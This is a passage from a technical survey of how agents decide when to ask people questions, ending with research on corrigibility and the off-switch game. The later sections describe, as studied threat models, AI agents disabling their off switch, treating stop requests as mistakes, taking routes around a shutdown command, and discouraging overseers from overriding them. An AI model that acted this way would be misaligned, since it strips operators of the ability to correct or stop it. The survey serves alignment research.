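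An agent that has to make one decision should usually give less weight to near-ties. If two routes differ by 0.1 points, choosing the wrong one loses only 0.1, and the operator will often answer wrongly when asked which is better. The delivery robot would do better to ask about lava, where a mistake could lose 26 points. Zhao and Jun count every wrongly ranked pair equally, which makes sense for a general ranking but not for a choice of route.

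### When no prior can be trusted

The value of information and information gain both depend on the prior. If the builder has no good reason to assign particular probabilities, the agent can choose the question that leaves the smallest worst-case regret. For a question that divides the possible rewards into sets $\mathcal{R}_j$, one for each answer, this is

$$\max_j \min_\pi \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_j} \left(V^*_r - V^\pi_r\right),$$

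where $V^*_r$ is the reward of the best policy under $r$. If the delivery robot considers only A and B possible, its lowest worst-case regret without asking is 4, from going round. After the lava question it knows the best route whatever the answer is, so the worst-case regret is zero. The grass question leaves it at 4, because A and B give the same answer.

Regan and Boutilier applied minimax regret to Markov decision processes in which the agent knows only bounds on the rewards. Their agent can ask whether a particular reward is above or below some number, which narrows the bounds. It doesn't need to know how probable each value within the bounds is.

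Zhang, Durfee and Singh use the same criterion for side effects. Their robot doesn't know which parts of its surroundings the operator would mind it changing, and it can ask about only a few of them. Until it has permission, it follows policies that don't change the parts it is unsure about. It measures regret against the best policy the operator would actually allow.

Suppose the delivery robot needs permission to cross either lava or a flowerbed. Crossing the lava is worth 10 points if she allows it, crossing the flowerbed 9, and going round, which is always allowed, 6. It can ask about one of them:

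| Question | Worst-case regret after a yes | Worst-case regret after a no |
|---|---|---|
| May I cross the lava? | 0 | 3 |
| May I cross the flowerbed? | 1 | 4 |

The robot should ask about the lava, because that guarantees a regret of at most 3. If the operator says no, the worst case is that she would have allowed the flowerbed. If the robot instead asks about the flowerbed and she refuses, it may miss the lava route, which is 4 points better than going round.

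This example also shows why a robot with reliable information about people's preferences should use it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that she allows the lava route and, independently, a 50% chance that she allows the flowerbed. The lava question is worth $0.01 \times 4 = 0.04$ points on average, and the flowerbed question is worth $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. The minimax rule ignores these probabilities and still asks about the lava, although the robot is almost certain of the answer.

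### Which rule suits which case

| Situation | Suitable way to choose |
|---|---|
| The agent can ask one question before a known decision | Pick the highest value of information, and consider asking the operator to choose between possible plans |
| Whole policies are too complicated to compare | Find a good policy question, then look for short trajectories that would reveal the answer to it |
| The agent can ask many questions and most candidates call for different plans | Use information gain, or rule out about half the candidates each time |
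| The agent will work in environments it hasn't seen | Use information gain about the reward function, and ask about new environments as well |
| The environment is known, but computing the value of every question takes too long | Look for information about the difference between policies that could be the best |
| The aim is to rank many options correctly | Ask about pairs whose order is still uncertain |
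| Nobody can justify a prior | Minimise the worst-case regret after the answer |

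## Deciding whether to ask, act or wait

Even the best question an agent can find may not be worth asking, because answering takes the operator's time and a late answer may be useless. The basic rule is to ask only if the expected value of information exceeds the penalty for asking, with both measured in points of reward.

After reading the operator's proxy, the delivery robot gives B a probability of 0.438. If it doesn't ask anything, it goes round the lava and gets 6 points. If it asks whether she dislikes lava, and she always answers correctly, it goes round after a yes and crosses for 10 points after a no. Its expected reward is then $0.438 \times 6 + 0.562 \times 10 \approx 8.25$, so asking is better if the penalty for asking is less than 2.25 points.

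Asking is less useful if the operator sometimes answers wrongly. If one answer in ten is wrong, B still has a probability of 8% after she says no, and crossing then yields about 7.6 points on average instead of 10. The expected reward with the question falls to 6.88, so the robot should ask only if asking reduces the reward by at most 0.88 points.

Someone has to decide how heavily to penalize each question. Boutilier includes the user's mental effort and the time needed to process the question, but gives each question a fixed penalty to keep the model simple. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active Reinforcement Learning* that keeping a person on call to answer without delay is itself costly.

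### Waiting for the answer

Suppose a reward loses a tenth of its value for each step of delay, and the robot stands still until the operator replies. If she always answers correctly and takes three steps to reply, asking is worth $8.25 \times 0.9^3 \approx 6.01$ points, barely more than the 6 points for going round at once. If she takes four steps to reply, asking is worth 5.41 points, and the robot should go round without asking.

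If the two routes start out the same way, the robot can ask before it sets off and wait for the answer while driving to the point where they separate. If the answer arrives by then, the robot loses no time.

In their 2012 paper on delayed answers, Cohn and colleagues plan the agent's question together with what it does while waiting for the answer. They model this as two linked processes. In one, the agent moves through the world and collects rewards. In the other, its knowledge state changes only when an answer arrives. The agent can have only one unanswered question at a time, and it knows the probability of each possible delay. Its movements don't affect the operator's answer, and the answer doesn't affect where its actions lead. The processes are linked only because each affects what the agent should do in the other.

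This makes it possible to split the value of a question and a waiting plan into three parts:

1. The cost of the question, which counts against it.
2. The average reward that the agent expects to collect while it waits, given how long the answer might take.
3. The discounted value of wherever the agent will be when the answer arrives, averaged over the possible answers. This assumes that it then follows the best plan for its new knowledge state and asks nothing more.

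For each question, the agent solves an ordinary planning problem that ends when the answer arrives, with the third part as a final reward. The solution is a plan for how to act while waiting. The agent then picks the question whose plan has the highest value.

Most of the computation goes into the third part, because the agent has to plan for every knowledge state that an answer could produce. Cohn and colleagues reduce this work by clustering knowledge states with similar mean rewards and planning once for each cluster. This works because, when the agent plans without further questions, the value of a knowledge state depends only on its mean reward. If the mean rewards of two knowledge states differ by at most $\epsilon$ for every state and action, their optimal values differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

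They tested the method on a small configuration task. An agent had to build a machine from three components, choosing one of three types for each, without being sure which types its user preferred. It couldn't undo a choice, and it lost 0.2 points for every step until it finished. At the start, it could ask one question about which type the user would choose for one component, and the answer took two steps.

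The agent that planned its question and its waiting together did best. It asked about a component it was unsure of and configured the ones it was surer about while it waited for the answer. A second agent kept to the plan it would have followed without a question and picked the most useful question for that plan. It did less well, because it had sometimes already configured the component that was most worth asking about. An agent that always waited for the answer did worst, and would have done better not to ask at all. The full version of the method planned for all 382 possible knowledge states. Grouping them into 20 clusters came close to the same performance with about 30% of the computation, but many of the states were duplicates, which made clustering easier than it might be elsewhere.

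### Planning more than one question ahead

The rule used so far compares asking one question with asking none, so it can reject a question that would be worth asking as the first of several.

Suppose again that one answer in ten is wrong, and that each question takes 1 point off the robot's score. Asking the lava question once is worth only 0.88 points, so the robot doesn't ask. But it could ask, go round after a yes, and ask again after a no, crossing only if the second answer is also no. If the errors are independent, this plan earns an average of 7.71 points and uses an average of 1.55 questions, which leaves 6.16 points after the deductions, slightly more than the 6 points for not asking. The second question is worth about 1.5 points, more than the first, because by then the robot intends to cross and a yes would stop it.

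Boutilier gives a starker example with seven outcomes. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes among the first six, and each of the six possible pairs is equally likely. She values each outcome in that pair at about 0.95 and each of the other four at about 0.05. Six decisions each lead to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability. The seventh always leads to a safe outcome worth about 0.75. One correct answer about one outcome narrows the six pairs to two at best. The best risky decision is then worth about 0.725, so the program would still choose the safe one. A program that looks only one question ahead therefore asks nothing. But three correct answers are always enough to identify the pair. If each question reduces the value by 0.02, asking three reduces it by 0.06, while identifying the pair raises it by 0.2.

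Boutilier's 2002 paper formulates the full problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent can't see the whole state and has to act on its beliefs about it. Here, the hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The agent can ask a question or make a final decision, which ends the process. The value of a knowledge state is then

$$V(\psi) = \max\Big\{\max_d \mathbb{E}_{\psi}[r(d)],\ \ \max_q \Big[-c(q) + \gamma \sum_j P(j \mid q, \psi)\,V(\psi_j)\Big]\Big\}.$$

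The first term is the expected reward of the best decision $d$ if the agent decides now. The second is the value of the best question $q$, whose cost is $c(q)$. Because $V$ also appears on the right-hand side, the value of a question includes the value of any further questions that the answer makes worthwhile. The one-question rule replaces this inner $V$ with the value of deciding immediately.

Solving this equation exactly is impractical, because there are infinitely many knowledge states and the value of each depends on others. Boutilier's program learns an approximate value function in advance, so it can choose questions quickly during the interview. For a problem with four outcomes, this preparation took over three hours on a computer of the time, and choosing a question then took a few hundredths of a second. Because the approximation was rough, the program sometimes went into loops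 or asked pointless questions.

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) uses two simpler approximations for a robot that asks questions during a task. At each step, the robot can ask a person which of two actions is better, and it does so if the expected gain exceeds a threshold. The pessimistic approximation assumes that the robot won't ask anything later. The optimistic one in effect assumes that the robot will know the true task from the next step onwards. For this approximation, the robot learns in advance how good each action would be under each possible task, then averages these values.

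The two errors can partly cancel. Before the delivery robot reaches the junction where its routes separate, the optimistic average is 8.25 points, as if the robot were certain to take the right route. A robot that never asked would get only 6. But at the junction, the averages are −3.1 for crossing and 6 for going round, so asking becomes worth 2.25 points and the robot asks.

In a driving simulation, this method scored higher with fewer questions than asking at random or whenever uncertainty was high. People in a user study also preferred its questions and its driving. But it assumes instant answers, so if the delivery robot's operator needed three steps to reply, asking at the junction would be too late. Myers and colleagues set the threshold by trying values until the robot asked roughly as often as they wanted, so the threshold doesn't measure how much an interruption disrupts the operator.

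### Assistance games as planning problems

In Boutilier's model, the user only answers questions. In an assistance game, the person also works on the task, and the assistant learns from what she does. If we fix a model of how the person behaves, finding the assistant's best policy again means solving a POMDP. The assistant can watch for a while before it acts, so it may not need to ask anything.

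*AssistanceZero* applies this to building houses in the video game Minecraft. Only the person knows which house she wants. She and the assistant can both place and break blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and they share one point for each correct change and lose one for each wrong change. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, while earlier studies had fewer than 20. Some jobs, such as digging a foundation, need little information about the goal, but the final decorations need a lot. The assistant can't ask questions in words, so it has to decide when it has seen enough to help.

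PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly learned to build nothing, because nearly every block it placed early in training was wrong and lost a point. AssistanceZero separates predicting what the person wants from deciding what to do. Its neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each cell separately, so it doesn't have to list the possible houses. The network also predicts what the person will do next, suggests actions and estimates future reward. A tree search uses these predictions to simulate possible futures, and the network learns to copy the actions the search selects.

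The researchers tested the assistants on new houses with a simulated person:

| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

It did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so the network had absorbed what the search found.

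The result depends on how well the simulated person matches real ones. The researchers compared eight models of human players. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than people do and predicted their actions poorly. Models that imitated recorded play predicted people well but built too slowly. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation and planning, and used it to train the assistant they tested with real people. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with this assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections: after someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the other wrong ones itself.

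AssistanceZero comes with no guarantee about how close it gets to the best possible assistant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves such guarantees for a simpler game with many short rounds. In each round, the person has a preference that the assistant can't see. She acts, the assistant responds to her action, and both receive the same reward. Her action earns reward and also gives the assistant evidence about what she wants, so she may do better to choose a less rewarding action that the assistant will understand.

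The number of possible pairs of strategies grows exponentially. With ten preferences and five actions each for the person and the assistant, there are about 30 billion. The researchers make the problem manageable by treating the assistant's strategy as a set of action pairs, one for each action the person might take. The person can then pick whichever pair suits her current preference. Adding an action pair helps less when the set is larger, because she already has more to choose from, and known algorithms can exploit these diminishing returns.

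Their algorithms earn at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a loss that grows as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that loss is an average of about 0.1 points per round over 10,000 rounds, when each round is worth at most 1 point. If the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, the loss grows only as $T^{1/2}$, or about 0.01 points per round. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63%, unless two classes of computational problems are the same, which most experts believe they are not.

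These guarantees don't cover the delivery robot. They require the person to follow a particular learning algorithm as well, and they assume the assistant sees the true reward after every round. Each preference applies to a single round, so the theory doesn't cover a long task in which an assistant gradually learns what one operator wants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave that case to future work.

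### When to stop asking

The value of further information must eventually fall below the penalty for asking, but an agent that looks only one question ahead may stop too early. Krueger and colleagues study an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options and sees the reward of its choice only if it asks, which carries a fixed penalty. The best strategy is to ask for some number of rounds and then stop for good. If asking isn't worthwhile now, it won't be worthwhile in the next round either, because the agent will know no more and have fewer rounds left to use the information.

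Choosing when to stop observing is difficult. One more observation rarely changes which option looks best, so a calculation that looks only one step ahead often gives it almost no value. Krueger and colleagues propose estimating how many observations in a row it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best. The agent keeps observing while the total cost of those observations is less than a set multiple of the regret it expects from committing to an option now. In simulations, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more reliable across low and high costs.

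A planning agent shouldn't use queries to get information about situations it can't avoid. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so learning what that position is worth can't improve any move. An agent can often learn where its actions lead without asking, so it may be best to explore first and ask about rewards later.

A different approach is to stop asking once the policy is good enough. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) have an agent request demonstrations until its policy is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that, given what the agent knows, the policy's regret is below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

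If an operator accepts a regret of up to 5 points, the delivery robot can go round without asking, because going round never loses more than 4. If she instead wants the regret to be below 1 point with 95% probability, the robot has to be at least 95% sure either that B is true or that it is false. When one answer in ten is wrong, that takes two more yeses than noes, or two more noes than yeses. After a first yes, B has a probability of about 87.5%, so the robot would have to ask again. But even perfect information would then raise its expected score by only half a point. If each question takes 1 point off the score, the robot should stop asking there, but the PAC rule doesn't count that deduction and so requires another question.

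To choose where a demonstration should start, Bajgar and colleagues classify the policy's choice in each state as correct, nearly correct or wrong compared with every alternative. The agent requests the demonstration it expects to be most informative about these labels. They prove that this process ends. While the policy falls short of the standard, it has a real chance of being clearly wrong in some state. An expert would behave differently there depending on whether the policy's choice is wrong, so watching her provides at least a minimum amount of information. The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it can gain that minimum only a finite number of times.

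With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the expected number of demonstrations is at most

$$\frac{4\,h\,|A|^2(|A|-1)^3|S|}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2}, \qquad h \le \ln(3)\,|S||A|(|A|-1),$$

where $h$ is the most uncertainty the agent can start with. For a grid of nine cells with four actions, $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this comes to about two billion. The bound proves that the agent will finish, but it is no use for estimating how many demonstrations to expect.

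The simulations needed far fewer demonstrations. In a small grid with unknown penalties for lava, mud and water, the agent learned an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs. With an earlier rule, which selected states where the expert's next action was hardest to predict, the agent learned nothing useful there because it kept querying a "jail" cell that it could never leave. Every action in that cell was equally good, so the expert chose at random. In a grid of 100 cells with random rewards, a version of the method that gave more weight to frequently visited states met the standard with $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$ after about 50 single-action answers. In a third test, the method did only about as well as an older rule that selects queries where the policy risks the most regret.

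Like the knowledge state it is based on, this standard is only meaningful if the true reward is among the candidates.

### Language-model assistants: asking or being corrected

Assistants built on language models have to make the same decision when a request is ambiguous. Many keep asking until the model's confidence reaches a threshold, say 90%, regardless of what is at stake. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the one-question rule instead. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, predicts how the user would answer each possible question in each case, and estimates how much the answers would improve its final choice. It asks the best question if the estimated improvement exceeds a fixed penalty for asking, and otherwise acts.

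One of their tests combined guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease from a patient's messages, worth 10. Others involved recommending flights and shopping online. Across 20 combinations of task, model and cost, the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18, although the researchers had tuned the alternatives separately for each setting. A sweep over costs in the guessing test, with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, also shows where it fails:

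| Cost per question | Best alternative | Value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 (asking nothing) | −0.96 |

If the model's probabilities were accurate, the rule would do at least as well on average as never asking, because it asks only when the gain exceeds the cost. The loss in the last row suggests that the model overestimated the value of its questions. Its stated probabilities were indeed less reliable for diseases than for animals. Dong and colleagues call the method parameter-free because it has no threshold to tune, but someone still has to set the cost of a question and the value of a correct answer.

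In many conversations, an assistant can also make an attempt and let the user correct it. REVOIR, the system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, compares this option with asking. It keeps a weighted list of guesses about the user's intent, and for each guess, a language model simulates how the user would answer a question or correct an action. The value of asking is the expected reward from acting on the answer, minus the user's effort in reading the question and replying. The value of acting is the expected reward now, plus the expected gain from trying again after a correction, minus the user's effort in making that correction.

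Suppose that each question to the delivery robot's operator, and each correction from her, subtracts 1 point, and that she makes no mistakes. Asking is worth $8.25 - 1 = 7.25$ points. If the robot instead sets off towards the lava and she calls it back in time whenever she minds, the expected value is $8.25 - 0.438 = 7.81$ points, because she steps in only 43.8% of the time. This works only if she is watching and the robot obeys. If she notices after the robot has entered the lava, the correction comes too late to prevent the 26-point loss.

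Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous factual questions with simulated users. When users could correct the assistant's answers, REVOIR asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more. When the first answer was final, choosing questions by information gain or asking until uncertainty fell below a threshold was about as accurate as REVOIR, but took 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions with GPT-5.4-mini. Letting that model reason for longer without REVOIR didn't solve the problem, because at higher reasoning settings it asked very few questions and worked on its answer instead.

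In the household planning test, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it satisfied 50–52%, about the same as an assistant that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1, so REVOIR stopped asking mainly because it estimated that further answers would change little.

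REVOIR looks only one step ahead. In the household test, it also had to ask all its questions before starting work, while the other assistants could ask as they worked. Simulated users don't get tired of questions, so a test with real people might favour a different balance between asking and acting.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

The same decision comes up in training, when a system has to compare millions of replies and can't ask a person about each pair. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small, fast model for most comparisons and sends the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a larger language model that reasons before it decides.

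A comparison can be uncertain because the two replies are about equally good, in which case a stronger judge can't help much. It can also be uncertain because the replies are unlike anything in the small model's training data. Xu and colleagues estimate this second kind of uncertainty from how far a pair lies from the training data, and send the pair to the judge if the estimate exceeds a threshold. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons, this worked better than sending the same number of pairs at random:

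| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The judge also took longer on the uncertain pairs. With 44.1% of pairs sent, the run took 3,007 seconds, compared with 2,615 for random pairs, so the number of calls slightly understates the time required.

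The effect on a model trained with these comparisons was smaller. Its win rate on a standard set of difficult prompts rose from 28.1% to 29.8% when the judge handled 18.3% of the comparisons. Sending the judge about as many randomly chosen comparisons raised it to 28.5%.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the system could also send its most uncertain pairs to human annotators. But the threshold doesn't account for the consequences of a wrong comparison, so the system would send an unfamiliar pair of nearly harmless replies to the judge before a more familiar pair in which one reply was dangerous.

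## Whether the agent goes on accepting correction

A robot that heads for the lava and relies on its operator to call it back is safe only if it stops when she calls. An agent that maximises reward doesn't automatically have a reason to stop, because it gets no more reward once someone has switched it off. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. One proposal is that uncertainty about the reward can make an agent corrigible.

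### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. The robot can act at once, bypassing the operator; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for the operator to either allow it or switch the robot off. The operator knows the action's value to her, $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over $U$.

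Suppose the way round the lava is blocked, so the delivery robot can only cross or stop. After reading the operator's proxy, it assigns probabilities of 0.438, 0.438 and 0.124 to A, B and C, so crossing is worth −3.1 points on average. If it waits for her decision and she never makes mistakes, she lets it cross under A and C and stops it under B. Waiting is therefore worth $0.562 \times 10 = 5.62$ points, and the robot should wait.

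This works because her decision depends on what she wants. If lightning stopped the robot equally often, waiting would be worth $0.562 \times (-3.1)$, or about −1.8 points, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with an operator who always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the better of the other two options. Its advantage is

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\ \ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}.$$

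The first term is the gain over switching off, here 5.62, and the second is the gain over crossing at once, here 8.76. Both are positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is the value of information from earlier sections, with the operator's decision as the answer.

### An operator who makes mistakes

The original analysis of mistakes assumed a bell-shaped belief about $U$ and an operator who errs less when more is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out the value of waiting for any belief and any error rates. If the delivery robot's operator errs with probability $e$ under every candidate, waiting is worth

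$$0.562 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.438 \times 20\,e = 5.62 - 14.38\,e.$$

This is better than switching off as long as $e$ is below 0.39. Above that, the robot switches itself off, which is useless but harmless. The outcome is worse when the robot is fairly sure that she doesn't mind lava:

| Probability of B | Crossing at once | Waiting, if she never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops being best | What the robot does above that rate |
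|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.438 | −3.1 | 5.62 | 39% | Switches itself off |
| 0.05 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% | Crosses without waiting |
| 0.01 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% | Crosses without waiting |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0% | Crosses without waiting |

A robot that is certain of the reward has no reason to wait for an operator who sometimes makes mistakes. In the table, waiting carries no penalty. At a probability of 0.05, waiting gains at most 1 point, so the robot would also cross if the penalty for interrupting the operator were more than 1 point.

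A fixed error rate may be too pessimistic. Under the response model used earlier, with $\beta = 1$, the operator would wrongly let the robot cross under B only about once in 500 million times. But the robot would then be basing its decision to obey her on that model.

An agent is sometimes right to ignore a stop request. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

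Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants would strengthen its incentive to wait but also make it less useful. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. The loss from extra uncertainty was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Benavoli and colleagues prove similar results for a robot that learns from the operator's preferences. When her rationality is limited, the robot stays under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility. A network that outputs a single estimate of the reward doesn't represent that uncertainty, so it behaves like the robot in the last row of the table.

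### Fully updated deference

As the robot learns more, it moves down the table and has less reason to wait. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, develops this into an objection to the whole approach. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes the argument to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which directed it at Stuart Russell's group in Berkeley.

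The objection is that the agent could instead avoid shutdown, learn what the operator wants by observing her, and then act on its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap. In their game, the robot can learn only from the operator's decision.

Suppose the delivery robot can disable its switch and then find out for certain whether the operator minds lava, for example by watching where she drives her own cart. It would cross under A and C and stop under B, which is worth 5.62 points, the same as waiting for an operator who never errs. If she errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 4.18 points, so disabling the switch is 1.44 points better. A robot that foresees this has a reason to disable the switch while it is still unsure.

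Making the robot's uncertainty permanent doesn't keep it open to correction. The robot has a reason to defer only if the operator's behaviour depends on the true reward, and in that case it can learn the reward from her behaviour. If no observation could reduce its uncertainty, it would learn nothing from her request to stop. It would then maximise the average reward under its beliefs, as if that were a fixed goal.

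The main reply is that an agent that has correctly learned what the operator wants no longer needs correcting. If it ignores a mistaken stop request, she is better off. *Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, gives four conditions under which an agent in an assistance game never keeps running when a vigilant operator would ask it to stop:

1. It knows her values from what it has observed.
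2. It can control whether it shuts down.
3. She doesn't request a shutdown when continuing would be better.
4. It knows everything she has observed that bears on her decision.

These conditions are demanding, and the first is the hardest to guarantee. People want an off switch mainly in case the builder has made a mistake, and a mistake in the prior or the response model could make the agent confident of the wrong reward. According to Arbital, a prior that reliably led to the right values would solve the problem, but nobody knows how to write one. The reply is more convincing for a delivery robot than for a very capable agent with a broad task, because the robot has only a few terrain weights to learn and may stay uncertain for its whole working life.

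Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that a correct goal may not be enough to make an agent accept correction. An agent that aims at human welfare has a reason not to harm people, but it can still gain by making the few people who can override it less likely to do so. The argument assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in correction, even of its own errors in carrying out the goal. Clark accepts that the incentive reverses if the agent is uncertain about its goal, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated and the people who can override it are rational enough.

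### A wrong reward model or prior

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can remove a robot's incentive to obey. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games.) Suppose a sign error gives lava a weight of +30 instead of −30 under B. Crossing is then worth 10 points under A, 40 under B and 10 under C. The robot is still unsure which candidate is true, but crossing is the better choice under all three, so it treats any stop request as a mistake.

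In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the operator, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error that makes it value the −50 outcome at +54, so it takes the risky action whatever the operator orders. This leads to the −50 outcome in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5 points, which is more than she can gain in the other cases. Giving her a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to follow it.

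The theorem about waiting requires a correct posterior, so it doesn't cover this robot. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) raises two related doubts: an agent may not learn people's actual preferences even if it values learning, and some agents may not value learning at all.

If the builder hard-codes obedience to the shutdown command, the operator can earn 0.9 points on average by ordering the safe action and then shutting down any robot that ignores the order. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which the command doesn't work, it takes that route. Carey considers two ways to prevent this:

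- The builder can reward the robot for shutting down. A robot without the error then also shuts down instead of working.
- The builder can make shutdown worth exactly as much to the robot as continuing. This works if avoiding the button costs the robot a little, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit.

One answer to Carey is to give the robot a prior broad enough to include the builder's possible mistakes. He replies that reasoning over every possible world and value function is intractable, and that the approximations could contain errors too. He recommends combining a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately with an agent that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't build one.

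### Private information

The off-switch game also assumes that the operator knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has file-deletion code that suits either version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. Only the user knows which version she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

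| User's system | Running code for 1.0 | Running code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0. This earns $(−1 + 5)/4 = 1$ point on average. The two do better if the assistant runs code for 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has code for 2.0, which earns $(3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75$. The best assistant therefore sometimes runs code without asking a user who makes no mistakes, even though both have the same goal.

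Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the assistant's observations add nothing to what the user already knows. They also construct cases in which giving the user more information, or giving the assistant less, makes the assistant wait less often. Letting the two exchange limited messages can have the same effect.

If the assistant can report everything it has observed, however, the user can safely make every decision. In the file example, she would run only matching code and earn $(3 + 5)/4 = 2$ points, more than under either policy above. So builders should make an agent report what it knows before it waits. That may be hard when the agent has seen far more than a person can read. The model also assumes a single decision, free feedback and a user who never errs.

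### A robot that expects signals

Even without a programming error, a robot can start with a prior so lopsided that nothing the operator does will change its plan. Lazarski and Fisac (2026) address this case in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They call a robot "corrigible" if a person can steer it to any goal on its list, so their results cover shutdown only if stopping is one of those goals.

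In one example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks beside the stack, or a tall shape, which needs one beside it and one on top. A standard robot assumes that the person builds as if alone, so it expects someone who wants the wide shape to always place a block beside the stack, and someone who wants the tall shape to do so half the time. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for the wide shape and sees the person place a block beside the stack, the probability rises only to $0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5) = 0.33$. The robot therefore puts its own block on top, which makes the tall shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot completes the tall shape by placing its block beside the stack. A person who wants the wide shape can't get it whenever the robot's starting probability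 for that shape is below 1/3.

Lazarski and Fisac's robot assumes that the person chooses each move partly for its effect on a robot like the standard one. Someone who wants the tall shape would then put the first block on top, because the standard robot responds more reliably to that move. The robot therefore takes a block beside the stack as a sign of the wide shape, and becomes certain of that shape from any starting probability above zero.

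Lazarski and Fisac prove that this method finds the best possible pair of strategies if every goal has its own signal and signalling has no downside for the person. Computing that pair takes about as much work as planning with a known goal. The proof assumes a perfectly rational person who reasons about the robot in this way. Someone who wants the tall shape but starts beside the stack, without meaning to signal anything, will get the wrong shape. They argue that their robot still gives people more control, because it responds more strongly to what people do.

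This solves the problem of a candidate with a very low probability. It doesn't help with Carey's faulty robot or with a goal the builder left off the list.

### Giving obedience priority over the task

Other proposals don't rely on uncertainty about the reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a weighted sum of five separate scores. In order of priority, the scores reward the agent for waiting for the operator, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The task score has a known limit, and the weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait.

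Nayebi proves that, if the weights on an agent's scores satisfy certain conditions, the best policy for a single decision always waits, keeps the switch working and tells the truth, even when the operator makes mistakes or knows less than the agent. Suppose the task reward lies between −20 and 20 points and has a weight of 1, and waiting has a weight of 100. The agent scores 100 for waiting and −100 for acting without permission or switching itself off, so it would have to gain 200 points elsewhere to justify not waiting. The other scores can't provide that many points if their weights satisfy the theorem's conditions.

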